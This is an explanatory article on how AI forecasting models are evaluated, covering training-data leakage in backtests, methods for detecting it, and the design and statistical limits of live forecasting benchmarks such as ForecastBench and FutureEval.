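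Timing also complicates comparisons with live forecasts. Liptay and colleagues publish the full record of one forecast, about whether a Nigerian university union would declare a new strike between October 15 and the end of 2025. The agent read about events on October 20 and was reasoning as of October 21, six days after that period began. This isn't leakage if the forecast's as-of date is October 21, but a live forecast from October 15 would have had six fewer days of news, so comparing the two would favor the snapshot.

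FutureSearch develops its forecaster on these snapshots, and its bot placed second of 284 in Metaculus' summer 2026 bot tournament. This is some indirect evidence that the snapshots are useful for development, but one bot's success isn't enough to establish that backtests on them rank different systems correctly. A direct test would run several agents on the same questions twice in one day, once with the live web and once with a snapshot from that day, and compare their scores after the questions resolve.

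## How much does a model's memory of events inflate a backtest?

A model with no search tool can still know the answer to a question if its training data covered the event. Nobody knows how much this leakage inflates backtests of current models. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) reports the best experiment so far, in which planting answers in a model's training data improved its average Brier score by up to 0.063. The paper's tests on deployed models found one sign of leakage, in OpenAI's GPT-5.5, but most of those tests could not reliably detect an effect much smaller than 0.05. A difference of 0.05 is about three times the gap between the best AI systems and superforecasters on ForecastBench in early 2026.

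A model can benefit from having trained on news of an event even if it never saw the benchmark question. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) gives the example of a company whose share price rises sharply after it announces a loan. News articles about the rise mention the announcement, so a model trained on them learns to connect the two. When it is later asked to "predict" the market's reaction, it may lean toward a rise without recalling any particular article.

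### Why a training cutoff is no guarantee

The usual precaution is to test a model only on questions that resolved after its training cutoff. Paleka and colleagues warn that a published cutoff doesn't guarantee that the model has seen nothing later, because developers publish it to tell users when answers may be out of date. The date may also cover only the main stage of training. Sarkar and Vafa note in *Lookahead Bias in Pretrained Language Models* (2024) that Llama 2's data for that stage ends in September 2022, but the data Meta used to tune it runs to July 2023.

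Paleka and colleagues give an example with a version of GPT-4o whose documented knowledge cutoff was October 2023. When they asked when Joe Biden had met Xi Jinping in 2023, its answer gave no meeting. When they told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date, November 15. The meeting was not public until November 8, so the model's training data seemed to include information from after the documented cutoff. But in October the press had already discussed a possible November visit, and Paleka and colleagues acknowledge that the date could have been a guess.

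A published cutoff date can also overstate how recent a model's knowledge is. *Dated Data* (2024) found that a model's knowledge of a particular source can end at a very different time from the reported cutoff, partly because web crawls contain a lot of older material. Asking the model for its cutoff is unreliable too. According to *LLMLagBench* (2025), some models give a date that is too early while making up events from long after their training ended.

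The release date is a safer limit, provided the developer doesn't change the model afterward. Even then, the hidden instructions that a chat service adds can contain newer facts. The instructions in Anthropic's Claude app reportedly mentioned Donald Trump's January 2025 inauguration to a model with a November 2024 cutoff. Paleka and colleagues suggest a buffer of a few months after the stated cutoff, but this leaves fewer usable questions, especially for the newest models, so researchers are tempted to use older questions and tell the model to ignore its memory of the outcomes.

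### Telling a model to forget

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, tested this approach on nine models and 477 Metaculus questions. Of the questions, 201 had resolved before the earliest of the models' training cutoffs (April 2024) and 276 after the latest (January 2025). The researchers told the models to use only knowledge from before January 1, 2023. They reasoned that if the instruction worked, the models should do about equally well on both groups.

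The models still did much better on the older questions. The "52% performance gap" in the abstract is the share of the original gap in Brier scores that remained when the models were given the instruction, not a 52% difference in accuracy.

The remaining gap was 0.086 for the three models trained to reason at length and 0.064 for the other six, or about 0.071 on average. If that is 52% of the original gap, the original was about 0.14. Not all of the paper's other numbers fit this estimate. In its opening illustration, the instruction raises the score on older questions from 0.11 to 0.13, compared with 0.26 on newer ones, which would close just 13% of the gap. The paper also reports a gap of 0.13 in a comparison with human forecasters and labels it as the result with the instruction, although it looks more like the result without it.

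The instruction closed 91% of the gap on business questions but only 33% on politics and geopolitics. Li and colleagues suggest that heavy news coverage makes memories of political events harder to suppress.

The gap was slightly larger when the models had to explain their reasoning, at 0.097 for the reasoning models and 0.067 for the others. About 98% of the explanations contained no explicit reference to later events, so the lack of such a reference is poor evidence that a forecast didn't draw on memory of them.

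Better prompts may reduce this leakage. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) found both potential and limitations in instructing a model to ignore later knowledge. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026) improved on those instructions across three benchmarks with prompts based on recalling relevant knowledge. The largest gains came on counterfactual questions, where the knowledge to suppress affects the answer only indirectly. Evaluators who use such prompts still have to measure how much leakage remains.

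### Asking for predictions that nobody could make

One way to detect memory leakage is to look for forecasts that contain something no one could have known at the time. Sarkar and Vafa gave Llama 2 the openings of 1,000 corporate earnings calls from September to November 2019 and asked it to predict each company's risks for 2020. When told to use only information available at the time of the call, it still mentioned "COVID-19", a name that did not yet exist, in 6.8% of its answers, compared with 12.2% without that instruction.

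Leakage can also change a model's answer without adding a telltale word. Llama 2 mentioned a pandemic or disease outbreak in 8.0% of its predictions for 2020, but in 2.2% of its predictions for 2019, which it based on calls from a year earlier. When Sarkar and Vafa added "supply chain" to the search terms, the figures rose to 26.6% for 2020 and 19.7% for 2019. A single warning about supply chains wouldn't prove leakage, since companies worried about them before the pandemic.

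In another test, the model read biographies of the two leading candidates in US House races from 2014 to 2022 and picked a winner. Even when the margin was between 0.5% and 2%, it was right 70% to 80% of the time. Sarkar and Vafa treat such close races as practically unpredictable, so they attribute this accuracy to knowledge from after the elections. But the biographies came from the website Ballotpedia, and the paper doesn't mention using versions saved before each election. If the pages had changed since then, the prompts may have included some of the results.

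Removing names and dates is not a reliable fix either. Sarkar and Vafa removed company names from 100 earnings calls, and GPT-4 still identified 70% of the companies, or 61% when they removed product names as well.

Sarkar and Vafa describe their tests as one-sided. Finding "COVID-19" in a model's 2019 forecast shows leakage, but the phrase's absence does not rule it out. The tests also do not measure how much a benchmark score would change without the leakage.

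### Why before-and-after scores mislead

The standard way to measure the effect is to compare a model's scores on questions that resolved before and after its cutoff. Zhang and Stadie made a similar comparison for five leading models, but used only ForecastBench questions that resolved at least 30 days after each model's documented cutoff, so none of the outcomes should have been in the training data. They split each model's questions at the median resolution date and compared its scores on the earlier and later halves.

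Four of the five models showed signs of leakage. Relative to the crowd's forecasts, their Brier scores were better on the earlier questions than on the later ones by 0.044 to 0.061. MiniMax-M3, the model with the latest cutoff, had a gap of only 0.017, which was not statistically significant.

Zhang and Stadie attribute the pattern to how recent each model's information is. A model trained through December has much more information about the situation in January than in July. It can use that information legitimately, so its score reflects a mix of skill, recent information and leakage. When they scored all five models on the same questions from March to July 2026, the gaps ranged from 0.001 to 0.017 and none was significant. This supports their explanation, although the intervals are wide enough to include gaps of about 0.04.

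Formally, they write a model's average Brier score as

*m*(*x*, *g*) = *m*₀(*x*, *g*) − *L*(*x*, *g*).

Here *x* is a measure of difficulty, such as the crowd's forecast, and *g* is the time from the training cutoff to the question's resolution. If *g* is negative, the model could have learned the outcome in training. *m*₀ is the score the model would get from legitimate knowledge alone, and *L* is the improvement from leakage, which is zero for questions that resolved after the cutoff. The inflation *B* is the average of *L* over questions that resolved before the cutoff.

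A backtest measures only *m*. If the average score before the cutoff is 0.12, the average without leakage could be anything from 0.12 to 1, so the inflation could be anything from 0 to 0.88. Scoring more questions doesn't narrow this range. If we assume that the model without leakage would do at least as well as always saying 50%, which scores 0.25, the inflation could still be anything from 0 to 0.13. Equal scores before and after the cutoff don't rule out leakage either, because the earlier questions may have been harder and leakage may have offset the difference.

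Li and colleagues' study is also a before-and-after comparison. Metaculus forecasters scored 0.232 on the older questions and 0.243 on the newer ones, so a difference in difficulty explains little of the models' gap. But human forecasters' knowledge doesn't stop at a training cutoff, as the models' does. Subtracting the human difference from the models' remaining gap of 0.071 leaves 0.060, which is within the range that Zhang and Stadie found without any possible leakage. The gap therefore can't be taken as an estimate of leakage, though Li and colleagues' models may still have had some, since the two studies used different models and questions.

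Li and colleagues also compared two models on the same questions from late 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, which they say has a January 2025 cutoff, scored 0.136, and GPT-5.1, with a September 2024 cutoff, scored 0.204. On later questions the two were much closer, at 0.23 and 0.21. This is better evidence of leakage, but DeepSeek may have learned more about the background to the events without seeing their outcomes. The paper doesn't give the number of questions in this comparison.

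### How a partial memory changes a score

Zhang and Stadie also model how leakage changes a single forecast. They assume that memory pulls the honest forecast *p* some fraction *w* of the way toward the outcome *o* (1 or 0):

leaked forecast = (1 − *w*)*p* + *wo*.

If *w* is 0, the memory has no effect, and if *w* is 1, the model simply gives the answer. The pull shrinks the forecast's error by a factor of 1 − *w*, so it shrinks the Brier score by the square of that factor. With *b* = (*p* − *o*)² as the honest Brier score, the improvement is

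*b* − (1 − *w*)²*b* = *b* · *w*(2 − *w*).

Suppose a model's forecast without memory of the event would be 30%, and the event happens. If memory moves the forecast 30% of the way toward the truth, it rises to 0.7 × 0.30 + 0.3 = 0.51. The Brier score falls from 0.49 to 0.24, which is about half the reduction that perfect memory would produce. The table compares this with a forecast of 90% without memory, for an event that also happens.

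| Pull toward the truth (*w*) | Forecast, starting from 30% | Brier | Forecast, starting from 90% | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 0.49 | 90% | 0.01 |
| 0.3 | 51% | 0.24 | 93% | 0.005 |
| 0.5 | 65% | 0.12 | 95% | 0.0025 |
| 1 | 100% | 0 | 100% | 0 |

A faint memory of an outcome can greatly improve a model's score, but only on questions where its forecast would otherwise have been badly wrong. Scores on two benchmarks with the same share of memorized outcomes can therefore be inflated by very different amounts if one benchmark contains more surprises.

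### Two ways to isolate leakage

Separating leakage from recent knowledge requires some information from outside the backtest. Zhang and Stadie propose two sources.

The simpler one is a known training cutoff. A model's legitimate knowledge should fade gradually as questions get further from the cutoff, but its memory of outcomes should stop there. A sudden worsening of the score at the cutoff therefore suggests leakage. Statisticians call this method regression discontinuity. In the notation above, the jump is

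*J*(*x*) = (limit of *m* as *g* falls to 0) − (limit of *m* as *g* rises to 0).

If *m*₀ doesn't jump at the cutoff, *J* equals the leakage just before it. *J* doesn't measure the leakage on questions that resolved a year earlier. It can also be too small, because little text about the last few outcomes may have reached the training data, and because some events that formally resolve after the cutoff, such as a vote that was never in doubt, are practically settled before it.

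The alternative is to compare the model with another one that can't know any of the outcomes but whose legitimate knowledge fades in the same way. Economists call this difference-in-differences. Suppose the tested model's average Brier score is 0.12 before its cutoff and 0.20 after, while the comparison model goes from 0.18 to 0.21 on the same questions. The inflation is then

*B* = (0.20 − 0.12) − (0.21 − 0.18) = 0.05,

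and the leakage-adjusted score is 0.12 + 0.05 = 0.17. The two models don't have to be equally good, but the honest change in their scores has to be the same. A much weaker model may have so little recent knowledge to lose that its score barely changes, which makes the tested model look as if it leaked. A comparison model whose knowledge fades faster than the tested model's will hide leakage.

The ideal comparison model would be the same model trained only on earlier text. *DatedGPT* (2026) comes close with a family of models whose training data ends in different years. When these models predicted stock returns from headlines, versions trained only through the preceding year achieved a Sharpe ratio, a measure of return relative to risk, of 3.20, compared with 3.65 for the latest version on the same headlines. The difference may not all be leakage, since the older versions also lacked legitimate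 news from earlier in the same year. Developers of the largest commercial models don't generally offer such a family, so outsiders have to use imperfect matches.

### Planting the answers

Zhang and Stadie created leakage themselves so they could test their methods where the correct result was known. They further trained two copies of Qwen3.5-35B, an open-weight model, on about 95 million tokens (pieces of words) of the same background text plus news-style documents about ForecastBench questions. One copy's documents gave the outcomes, while the other's covered the same topics with the outcomes removed, so both copies gained recent knowledge but only the first was trained on the answers.

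The experiment covered 988 questions that the original model was not already confidently getting right. Zhang and Stadie randomly assigned each question 0, 1, 4, 16 or 64 copies of the documents. The difference between the two models' Brier scores then showed how much the answers helped:

- With no documents, the difference was −0.003, which is consistent with zero.
- A single document improved the score by about 0.01.
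- Sixteen improved it by about 0.04.
- Sixty-four improved it by 0.063.

The gains were larger on harder questions, roughly as the formula predicts. At 64 documents, the improvement was 0.010 on the easiest fifth and 0.128 on the hardest fifth. The formula's prediction fell within the measured interval for seven of the ten groups sorted by difficulty and dose. Its largest error was on the hardest questions, where the model used the answers less than the formula assumes.

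Zhang and Stadie then analyzed the contaminated model as an outsider would, by looking for a jump at its artificial cutoff. They found a jump of 0.052, compared with a nonsignificant 0.012 for the other copy. But the average inflation on the planted questions was 0.024, less than half the jump. The difference seems to come mainly from a side effect of the planted documents. Because 83% of the outcomes were No, the model learned to give lower probabilities on all questions, including those about the period after the cutoff, where Yes was more common. This worsened its scores for that period and enlarged the jump.

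A jump can therefore reveal contamination while giving a poor estimate of its size. The experiment also used only one base model and added a concentrated dose of documents after the model's main training had finished. Ordinary training data mentions an event in many contexts, among far more unrelated text. Accuracy showed a similar rise with dose in Hubble, a separate set of models whose developers planted test answers during the main training. Sixteen copies of an answer raised accuracy by about 21 percentage points, but those tests were ordinary knowledge questions, not forecasts.

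### What the tests found in deployed models

Zhang and Stadie applied both methods to commercial and open-weight models. The last column gives the smallest effect each test would detect 80% of the time.

| Test | Models | Estimated leakage | Smallest detectable effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jump at the model's own cutoff, compared with MiniMax-M3 and Claude Opus 4.7 | DeepSeek-V3.1, Kimi-K2.6, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 | −0.051 to +0.034 | 0.053 to 0.111 |
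| Change in scores after July 2025, compared with GPT-5 | Qwen3.5, Kimi-K2.6, DeepSeek-V3.2, GLM-4.7, MiniMax-M3 | −0.034 to +0.020 | 0.046 to 0.098 |

None of these tests found significant leakage. All five models in the second row did better before July 2025, by 0.006 to 0.060, but the comparison with GPT-5 removed or reversed most of that advantage. Replacing GPT-5 with the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo raised the estimate for Qwen3.5 from 0.020 to 0.055. Neither estimate is statistically significant, but the change illustrates how a weak comparison model could inflate the result.

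Another test of GPT-5.5 was the exception. ForecastBench archives forecasts that models made before the outcomes were known, so they can't contain leakage. Zhang and Stadie compared GPT-5.5's backtest with archived forecasts from two related models, GPT-5 Mini and GPT-5.1. GPT-5.5's advantage dropped by 0.078 at its December 2025 cutoff (95% interval 0.057 to 0.124).

This is fairly good evidence that GPT-5.5 had learned some outcomes, but the size of the effect is uncertain because only 60 of the questions resolved before the cutoff, against 339 after. Zhang and Stadie also tested dates that were not cutoffs, where there should have been no jump, and found jumps as large as 0.048. The interval for the main estimate, which uses a window of 90 days on each side of the cutoff, lies above all of these. With a 120-day window, the estimate is 0.061 and its interval starts at 0.024, below the largest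 of these jumps, so the result stands out less clearly.

In the first test in the table, GPT-5.5's jump at the same date was only 0.034 and not significant. That is compatible with the 0.078 jump, because the comparison models in the first test had January 2026 cutoffs and may have memorized the same outcomes. If so, subtracting their scores also subtracted some of GPT-5.5's leakage. Still, the 0.078 shouldn't simply be added to GPT-5.5's backtest scores, because it may overstate the inflation. If it did so by the same ratio as in the planted experiment, the true figure would be about 0.036, but there is no particular reason to expect the same ratio.

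The method also finds signs of contamination in dated programming problems, where other evidence had already pointed to it. Relative to newer models, GPT-4o's success rate dropped by 9 percentage points at its cutoff, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's dropped by 9.5 at its own. The evidence for Claude became marginal after Zhang and Stadie adjusted for the problems' difficulty.

### Tracing leaked claims in a model's reasoning

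Another approach is to look for leaked facts directly. In *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026) use an automated system to split a model's explanation into individual claims. The system finds the earliest date each claim could have been public knowledge, searching the web if necessary, and marks the claim as leaked if that date is after the as-of date. It then reruns the forecaster with different combinations of claims to estimate how much each one affects the prediction.

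This last step uses Shapley values, which come from game theory. A claim's Shapley value is the average change in the prediction score when the claim is added, taken over every order in which the claims could appear. If φᵢ is the value for claim *i*, the measure of leakage is

(sum of |φᵢ| over leaked claims) / (sum of |φᵢ| over all claims).

If an explanation has three claims with influences of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and only the second is leaked, the result is 30%.

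Zhang and colleagues tested three models without web search on 1,942 questions that resolved before the models' cutoffs and 827 that resolved afterward. They told the models to respect the as-of date.

| Model | Leaked share, older questions | Leaked share, questions after the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 5.2% | 0.6% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 2.7% | 0.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.0% | 0.2% |

The shares in the last column should be zero, since the models could not have known the outcomes. They are slightly above zero, apparently because of invented claims with later dates. The much higher shares on older questions are good evidence that the measure detects real memories.

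However, the leaked share doesn't measure how much leakage improved a model's accuracy. When Qwen3.5 reviewed its own answers for later information, its leaked share fell from 5.2% to 1.6%, but its Brier score worsened only from 0.195 to 0.201. Kimi's leaked share fell from 2.7% to 1.7% with no change in its score. The leaked claims may have had little effect, or the models may have stopped mentioning what they remembered but continued to use it. Li and colleagues' clean explanations make the second possibility hard to dismiss.

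Other tasks produced much larger effects. Zhang and colleagues asked Qwen3.5 to rank stocks by their returns over the six months from December 2019, which included the start of the pandemic. It scored 0.704, where random guessing scores 0.5, and 26% of its influential reasoning was leaked. Self-review reduced the score to 0.602 and the leaked share to 10.3%. But on US Supreme Court cases, self-review lowered the score only from 0.815 to 0.813, probably because earlier rulings and arguments already provide most of the useful evidence.

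Zhang and colleagues treat such drops as a measure of how much of the original performance came from contamination. This seems too strong, because self-review could also remove valid claims or make the model more cautious. Their full system, TimeSPEC, searches for older evidence, checks every claim and is designed to base the final forecast only on claims that pass. But the language model that writes the forecast still has the same memory, and nothing guarantees that it uses only the approved claims.

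### What a null result leaves open

The studies agree that telling a model to ignore later events reduces leakage but doesn't eliminate it. They also agree that leakage is very uneven, with the largest effects on heavily reported events and on outcomes that were hard to predict from earlier evidence. They don't agree on a typical amount of inflation, and their numbers can't be averaged because a 6.8% rate of mentioning COVID-19, a 5.2% leaked share and a Brier score jump of 0.078 measure different things.

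Nor do Zhang and Stadie's null results show that the other models were clean. Suppose a model's honest Brier score would be 0.20 and memory pulls every forecast 12% of the way toward the outcome. By the formula, its score would improve by

0.20 × 0.12 × 1.88 = 0.045.

Even the most sensitive test in the table would miss an effect of this size about one time in five, and the least sensitive would usually miss it.

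Even a much larger test could miss some kinds of leakage. Qwen3.5's developer gives its cutoff only as 2026, so the model may have learned outcomes from both before and after the July 2025 dividing line. If it remembered both periods equally well, comparing them would not reveal the leakage. A test at the cutoff can also miss memories of famous events from years earlier, because it compares only questions that resolved around the cutoff.

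Zhang and Stadie therefore recommend publishing an adjusted score only with a confidence interval, and only when a well-matched comparison model is available. For Qwen3.5, that interval runs from −0.063 to +0.074. Even if GPT-5 is a suitable comparison, a backtest score of 0.12 on similar questions would be compatible with a score of 0.19 without memory of the events.

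## What do live questions fix, and what do they leave unfixed?

Nobody can yet measure memory leakage precisely enough to subtract it from a score. A live benchmark avoids the problem by collecting forecasts before anyone knows the outcome. The outcome can't be in the model's training data or in search results. The model also can't deduce it from the choice of question, because the people who chose the question didn't know the outcome either. Metaculus calls its live benchmark "guaranteed leak-proof" for this reason.

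Live questions prevent leaked outcomes only if the outcome is still unknown when the model answers, and a platform may list a question as open for days after the event. They don't fix unclear wording. They also produce results slowly, and many of those results depend on the same few events.

### How ForecastBench works

The Forecasting Research Institute starts a new round of ForecastBench every two weeks, with 500 yes-or-no questions. Half are market questions from Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative. The other half are dataset questions, which a program writes by filling in templates from databases. One asked whether the swimmer Summer McIntosh would still hold a particular world record on October 28, 2025. Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, in *Put your AI forecaster to the test on ForecastBench*, describe a round roughly as follows:

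1. Ten days before forecasts are due, the system draws the questions from a larger bank.
2. At the start of the due date, the institute publishes them, and teams have 24 hours to submit probabilities.
3. A day later, anyone can download the forecasts.
4. After 14 days the institute begins to resolve them, and it updates the results every night.
5. After 50 days the model appears on the leaderboard.

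Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger write in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that models wait a long time to join the leaderboard because a reliable score takes around 50 days of forecasts. OpenAI's GPT-5, for example, first took part on August 31, 2025, and was due to join the leaderboard on October 20.

A market question needs one forecast, of the final outcome. In the version that Karger and colleagues presented in 2025, a dataset question needs up to eight, for dates between 7 days and 10 years ahead. The institute averages the scores on market questions and dataset questions separately, then weights the two averages equally. To appear on the leaderboard, a model must answer at least 95% of the questions, and Dominus notes that the institute records any missing forecast as 50%.

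Models released months apart answer different questions, so the institute also adjusts scores for difficulty. For market questions it measures difficulty by the Brier score of the market's own forecast. For dataset questions it uses a two-way fixed effects model, which in its simplest form is

score of forecaster *i* on question *j* = *aᵢ* + *bⱼ* + error.

Here *bⱼ* is the difficulty of the question and *aᵢ* is the part of the score attributed to the forecaster. Someone who scores 0.20 on a question where others average 0.30 gets credit for doing well on a hard question. The method needs forecasters who have answered some of the same questions, and Bastani and colleagues acknowledge that the ranking becomes less certain when few questions overlap.

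### FutureEval, MiniBench and LEAF

Metaculus' benchmark, FutureEval, combines a leaderboard of models that all receive the same short prompt, tournaments for bots built by outside developers, and human forecasts on some of the tournament questions. The main tournament runs three times a year. Some of its questions come from the public Metaculus site, and Metaculus writes the rest for the tournament.

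Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* describes the early 2026 tournament, which had 173 bots and 327 questions. A new question opened every two hours and closed 90 minutes later. Ten professional forecasters also answered 100 of these questions. They had three days for each, and the bots answered during the last 90 minutes. Metaculus hid the professionals' forecasts so that the bots couldn't copy them.

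MiniBench is a faster version with about 60 questions every two weeks. Software writes and resolves all of them, so Metaculus (2026) expects the results to be "slightly noisier".

Tan, Parmar and colleagues (2026) call *LEAF* a living benchmark. It covers Polymarket questions, share prices, electricity demand and the weather, and they keep adding newer test periods so that the outcomes fall after the models' training cutoffs. But they already know the outcomes when they build each test set, and an AI agent gathers the background news through a search engine with a date limit. LEAF is therefore a regularly refreshed backtest, with the leakage risks of any other backtest.

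Tan and colleagues checked for one of these risks by having 47 specialists examine 500 news items, and 8.6% contained later information. When two AI fact-checkers had to agree on an item's date and accuracy, the rate fell to 1.6%. Five of the eight remaining leaks were off by one day. But LEAF has roughly 110 filtered news items for each of its 66 Polymarket targets, so a low rate per item could still affect many forecasts.

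| | Who writes the questions | Who resolves them | What happens to ambiguous ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| ForecastBench, market half | Users and staff of four platforms | The platforms | ForecastBench inherits the platform's decision |
| ForecastBench, dataset half | A program with templates | A program that reads the databases | Fixed templates leave less room for ambiguity |
| FutureEval tournament | Metaculus' writers and users | Metaculus | Metaculus annuls them |
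| MiniBench | Software | Software | More errors are likely |
| LEAF, Polymarket part | Polymarket | Polymarket, mostly through UMA | LEAF inherits Polymarket's decision |

In the spring tournament, Metaculus left 30 of the 327 questions (9%) unscored, close to its historical annulment rate of about 8%. Only one of the 100 questions that the Pros also answered was annulled, compared with 29 of the 227 that only bots answered (13%). Metaculus says it chose the Pro questions at random, apart from some scheduling constraints, and a random draw would produce a gap this wide less than one time in a thousand. Perhaps staff checked the Pro questions more carefully, or the Pros noticed problems and pointed them out. If careful checking is the reason, it prevented most annulments among the Pro questions.

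### When an open question already has an answer

A question can stay open on a platform after everyone knows the answer. On Polymarket, the proposal and dispute process can delay a resolution by hours or days. Fan, Sun and Zhao (2026), in *Whether Is Not When*, therefore dated 208 unscheduled geopolitical events by the first web report that met the market's rules rather than by the time of resolution. Their dates implied the same outcome that Polymarket recorded for 98% of the markets involved.

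A single event can settle many questions at once. When the United States struck Iran on February 28, 2026, Polymarket had 18 open markets on whether it would do so by that day or by various later dates. All 18 were certain to resolve Yes as soon as the news was out. A benchmark that collected forecasts that evening could have included many questions that a forecaster could answer just by reading the headlines.

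Market prices can help detect questions that are already settled. Fan and colleagues looked for the moment when a market's price reached 95% and then stayed at or above 90%. That moment differed from the first web report by a median of two minutes, but they could identify it only in hindsight. An extreme price also doesn't prove that a question is settled. Excluding every question with an extreme price would remove about half of ForecastBench's market questions, including many genuine forecasting questions about unlikely events.

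ForecastBench's ten-day gap between choosing questions and collecting forecasts creates another opportunity for questions to settle. Suppose an event has a 20% chance of happening within 60 days and is equally likely on each day. The chance that it happens in the first ten is

1 − 0.8^(10/60) ≈ 3.7%.

On those questions, a system with web search can give a probability of almost 100%, while a model without search that still gives 20% gets a Brier score of 0.64. Over a large set of such questions, the system with search would gain about 0.023 in average Brier score without forecasting anything. Removing any question that had settled by the due date would eliminate this advantage.

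Some dataset questions are partly settled by design. The conflict questions count events over the 30 days before the resolution date, so at the 7-day horizon, 23 of those days have already passed when the forecast is due. A system that can read the conflict database may be able to count most of the events, although the newest records may not be available yet.

Bosse and colleagues' question set has the same problem on a larger scale. They wrote the questions by October 2, 2025, about events from October 15 onward, but did most of the research for the forecasts between October 21 and 23, with some retries on October 27. They do not report removing questions that had been settled in the meantime. One question asked whether the US government would be shut down for at least five consecutive days between October 15 and December 31. The government had been shut down since October 1, so by October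 20 the answer was Yes, unless the full criteria required a new shutdown. Another asked whether at least ten hostages in Gaza would be released alive in the same period. Hamas had freed the last living hostages on October 13, so No was practically certain.

If the 436 Yes outcomes were spread evenly over the 78-day window, about 34 would have happened before October 21. The true number is probably lower, because many questions concerned figures for November or December. Liptay and colleagues later removed some such questions when they built their own benchmark from the set.

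Researching questions even a couple of days apart can bias a comparison. Bosse and colleagues found that breaking a question into smaller ones improved Gemini 3 Pro's Brier score from 0.141 to 0.132 on 500 questions, but they researched the smaller questions two days after the original ones. At the same even rate, about four of the 500 events would have happened in those two days. If the model had otherwise given those events a 40% chance, learning that they had happened would explain only about 0.003 of the improvement, but other news from the extra days could also have helped.

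Metaculus' standard prompt can also mislead models. It includes the statement that the resolution criteria "have not yet been satisfied", which is false if the event has happened and the question is still open. A model that relies on this statement instead of the news will then do worse than one that disregards the statement. FutureEval's 90-minute window reduces this risk, but staff still have to make sure the event hasn't happened before the question opens.

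### Which questions resolve in time

When a model joins ForecastBench's leaderboard after 50 days, only the 7-day and 30-day dataset forecasts from its first round have come due. The benchmark began collecting forecasts in 2024, so no three-, five- or ten-year forecast could have come due by December 2026. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* (2026) criticizes the benchmark because the questions resolved so far are mostly dataset questions with the shortest horizons. The dates support this criticism, although Good Judgment has an interest in making it because it sells forecasts by superforecasters.

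Short-term accuracy may be a poor predictor of long-term accuracy. Next week's outcome often depends on whether anything changes at all, while next year's depends more on how a conflict or an industry develops. Paleka and colleagues cite research on financial markets to support this concern, but nobody can test it properly for current models until their long-term forecasts resolve.

The questions that resolve early are also a biased sample. One ForecastBench question asked in 2025 whether a human would set foot on Mars by 2030. Like the Sudan question, it can resolve early only if the answer is Yes. Suppose a round contains 1,000 questions with one-year deadlines, each with a 20% chance of Yes. After 50 days, about 30 have resolved, all of them Yes. On these, a forecaster who gave every question 30% scores 0.49, better than the 0.64 of one who gave the correct 20%. By the end of the year,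 the forecaster who said 20% is ahead, with 0.16 against 0.17. Forecasters can't use this bias to deduce answers, as they can in a backtest, but removing it means waiting even longer, until each question's deadline. Scoring unresolved questions against the crowd's forecast is faster, but it measures agreement with the crowd.

By the time a score is reliable, developers are often using newer models. In the spring tournament, the best of Metaculus' own fixed-prompt bots used GPT-5.1, while nine of the ten highest-placed outside developers who answered a survey were already using GPT-5.4, at least as part of their systems. An older model also can't keep adding forecasts to its score indefinitely, because its knowledge of the world becomes outdated. Metaculus' leaderboard counts only forecasts made within a year of a model's first one.

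Automation keeps the supply of questions steady but narrows the topics. By Karger and colleagues' count, 68% of ForecastBench questions came from five databases, each with only a few templates. All the questions from one database asked whether it would be warmer at a French weather station on a later date. Questions from one conflict template ask whether a month's events will exceed ten times the sum of one and the past monthly average. A country that averages four riots a month would need more than 50, so the answer is nearly always No. Whether a share price will rise is close to a coin toss, so those questions add noise and do little to separate good forecasters from bad ones. Good Judgment adds that developers now know the templates and sources and can train their models for them.

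Markets have their own topic biases. Just over half of the Polymarket questions in the same count were about sports. FutureEval's writers largely avoid entertainment. Bosse and colleagues' agents generated a broader mix of questions from news articles, and the largest topic, regulation, made up 22.5%. But 121 of the 1,499 questions were about diplomacy over Gaza.

### How many questions a comparison needs

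Suppose two systems answer the same questions and one is better by 0.02 in average Brier score, about the size of the gaps at the top of ForecastBench. On each question, subtract one system's score from the other's, and assume that these differences have a standard deviation of 0.2. The number of independent questions needed to detect the gap is

*n* = ((1.96 + 0.84) × 0.2 / 0.02)² = 784.

The 1.96 sets a 5% risk of a false alarm, and the 0.84 sets an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Halving the gap from 0.02 to 0.01 quadruples the number of questions needed, to 3,136. If the systems' forecasts are more alike, with a standard deviation of only 0.1, a gap of 0.02 can be detected with 196 questions.

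The same formula gives the smallest difference that each benchmark could reliably detect, if it used the Brier score and its questions were independent:

| Question set | Questions | Smallest detectable difference |
|---|---|---|
| One MiniBench | About 60 | 0.072 |
| FutureEval, spring 2026, with Pros | 99 | 0.056 |
| FutureEval, spring 2026, all scored | 297 | 0.032 |
| One ForecastBench round, all resolved | 500 | 0.025 |

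FutureEval uses a logarithmic scale, but its results have the same problem. The top ten bots in spring averaged 13.2 to 18.9 points per question, with 95% intervals about 8.5 points wide on average. Metaculus concluded that none of the ten clearly stood out from the others.

Unequal weights make the problem worse. Dominus reports that the superforecasters' overall ForecastBench score gives the same weight to 57 resolved market questions as to 521 dataset questions, so each market question counts about nine times as much. If scores vary equally on both kinds, the 578 questions provide only as much precision as about 205 with equal weights:

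4 / (1/57 + 1/521) ≈ 205.

### Shared causes and bold bets

These calculations assume independent questions, but one election or war can affect dozens of them. If questions come in groups of *m*, and the score differences within a group have a correlation of *ρ*, the effective number is approximately

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*).

A week before the strike on Iran, Polymarket had 25 open markets that differed only in the deadline. If 784 questions came in groups of 25, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, they would provide about as much information as 231 independent ones. It would take about 2,670 such questions to restore the original 80% chance of detecting the gap.

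Metaculus tries to limit this effect by giving less weight to some related questions in the bot-only part of its tournament. In spring, removing the weights changed the top ten only by swapping the bots in eighth and tenth place. The weights can't correct the confidence intervals for connections between questions that nobody noticed.

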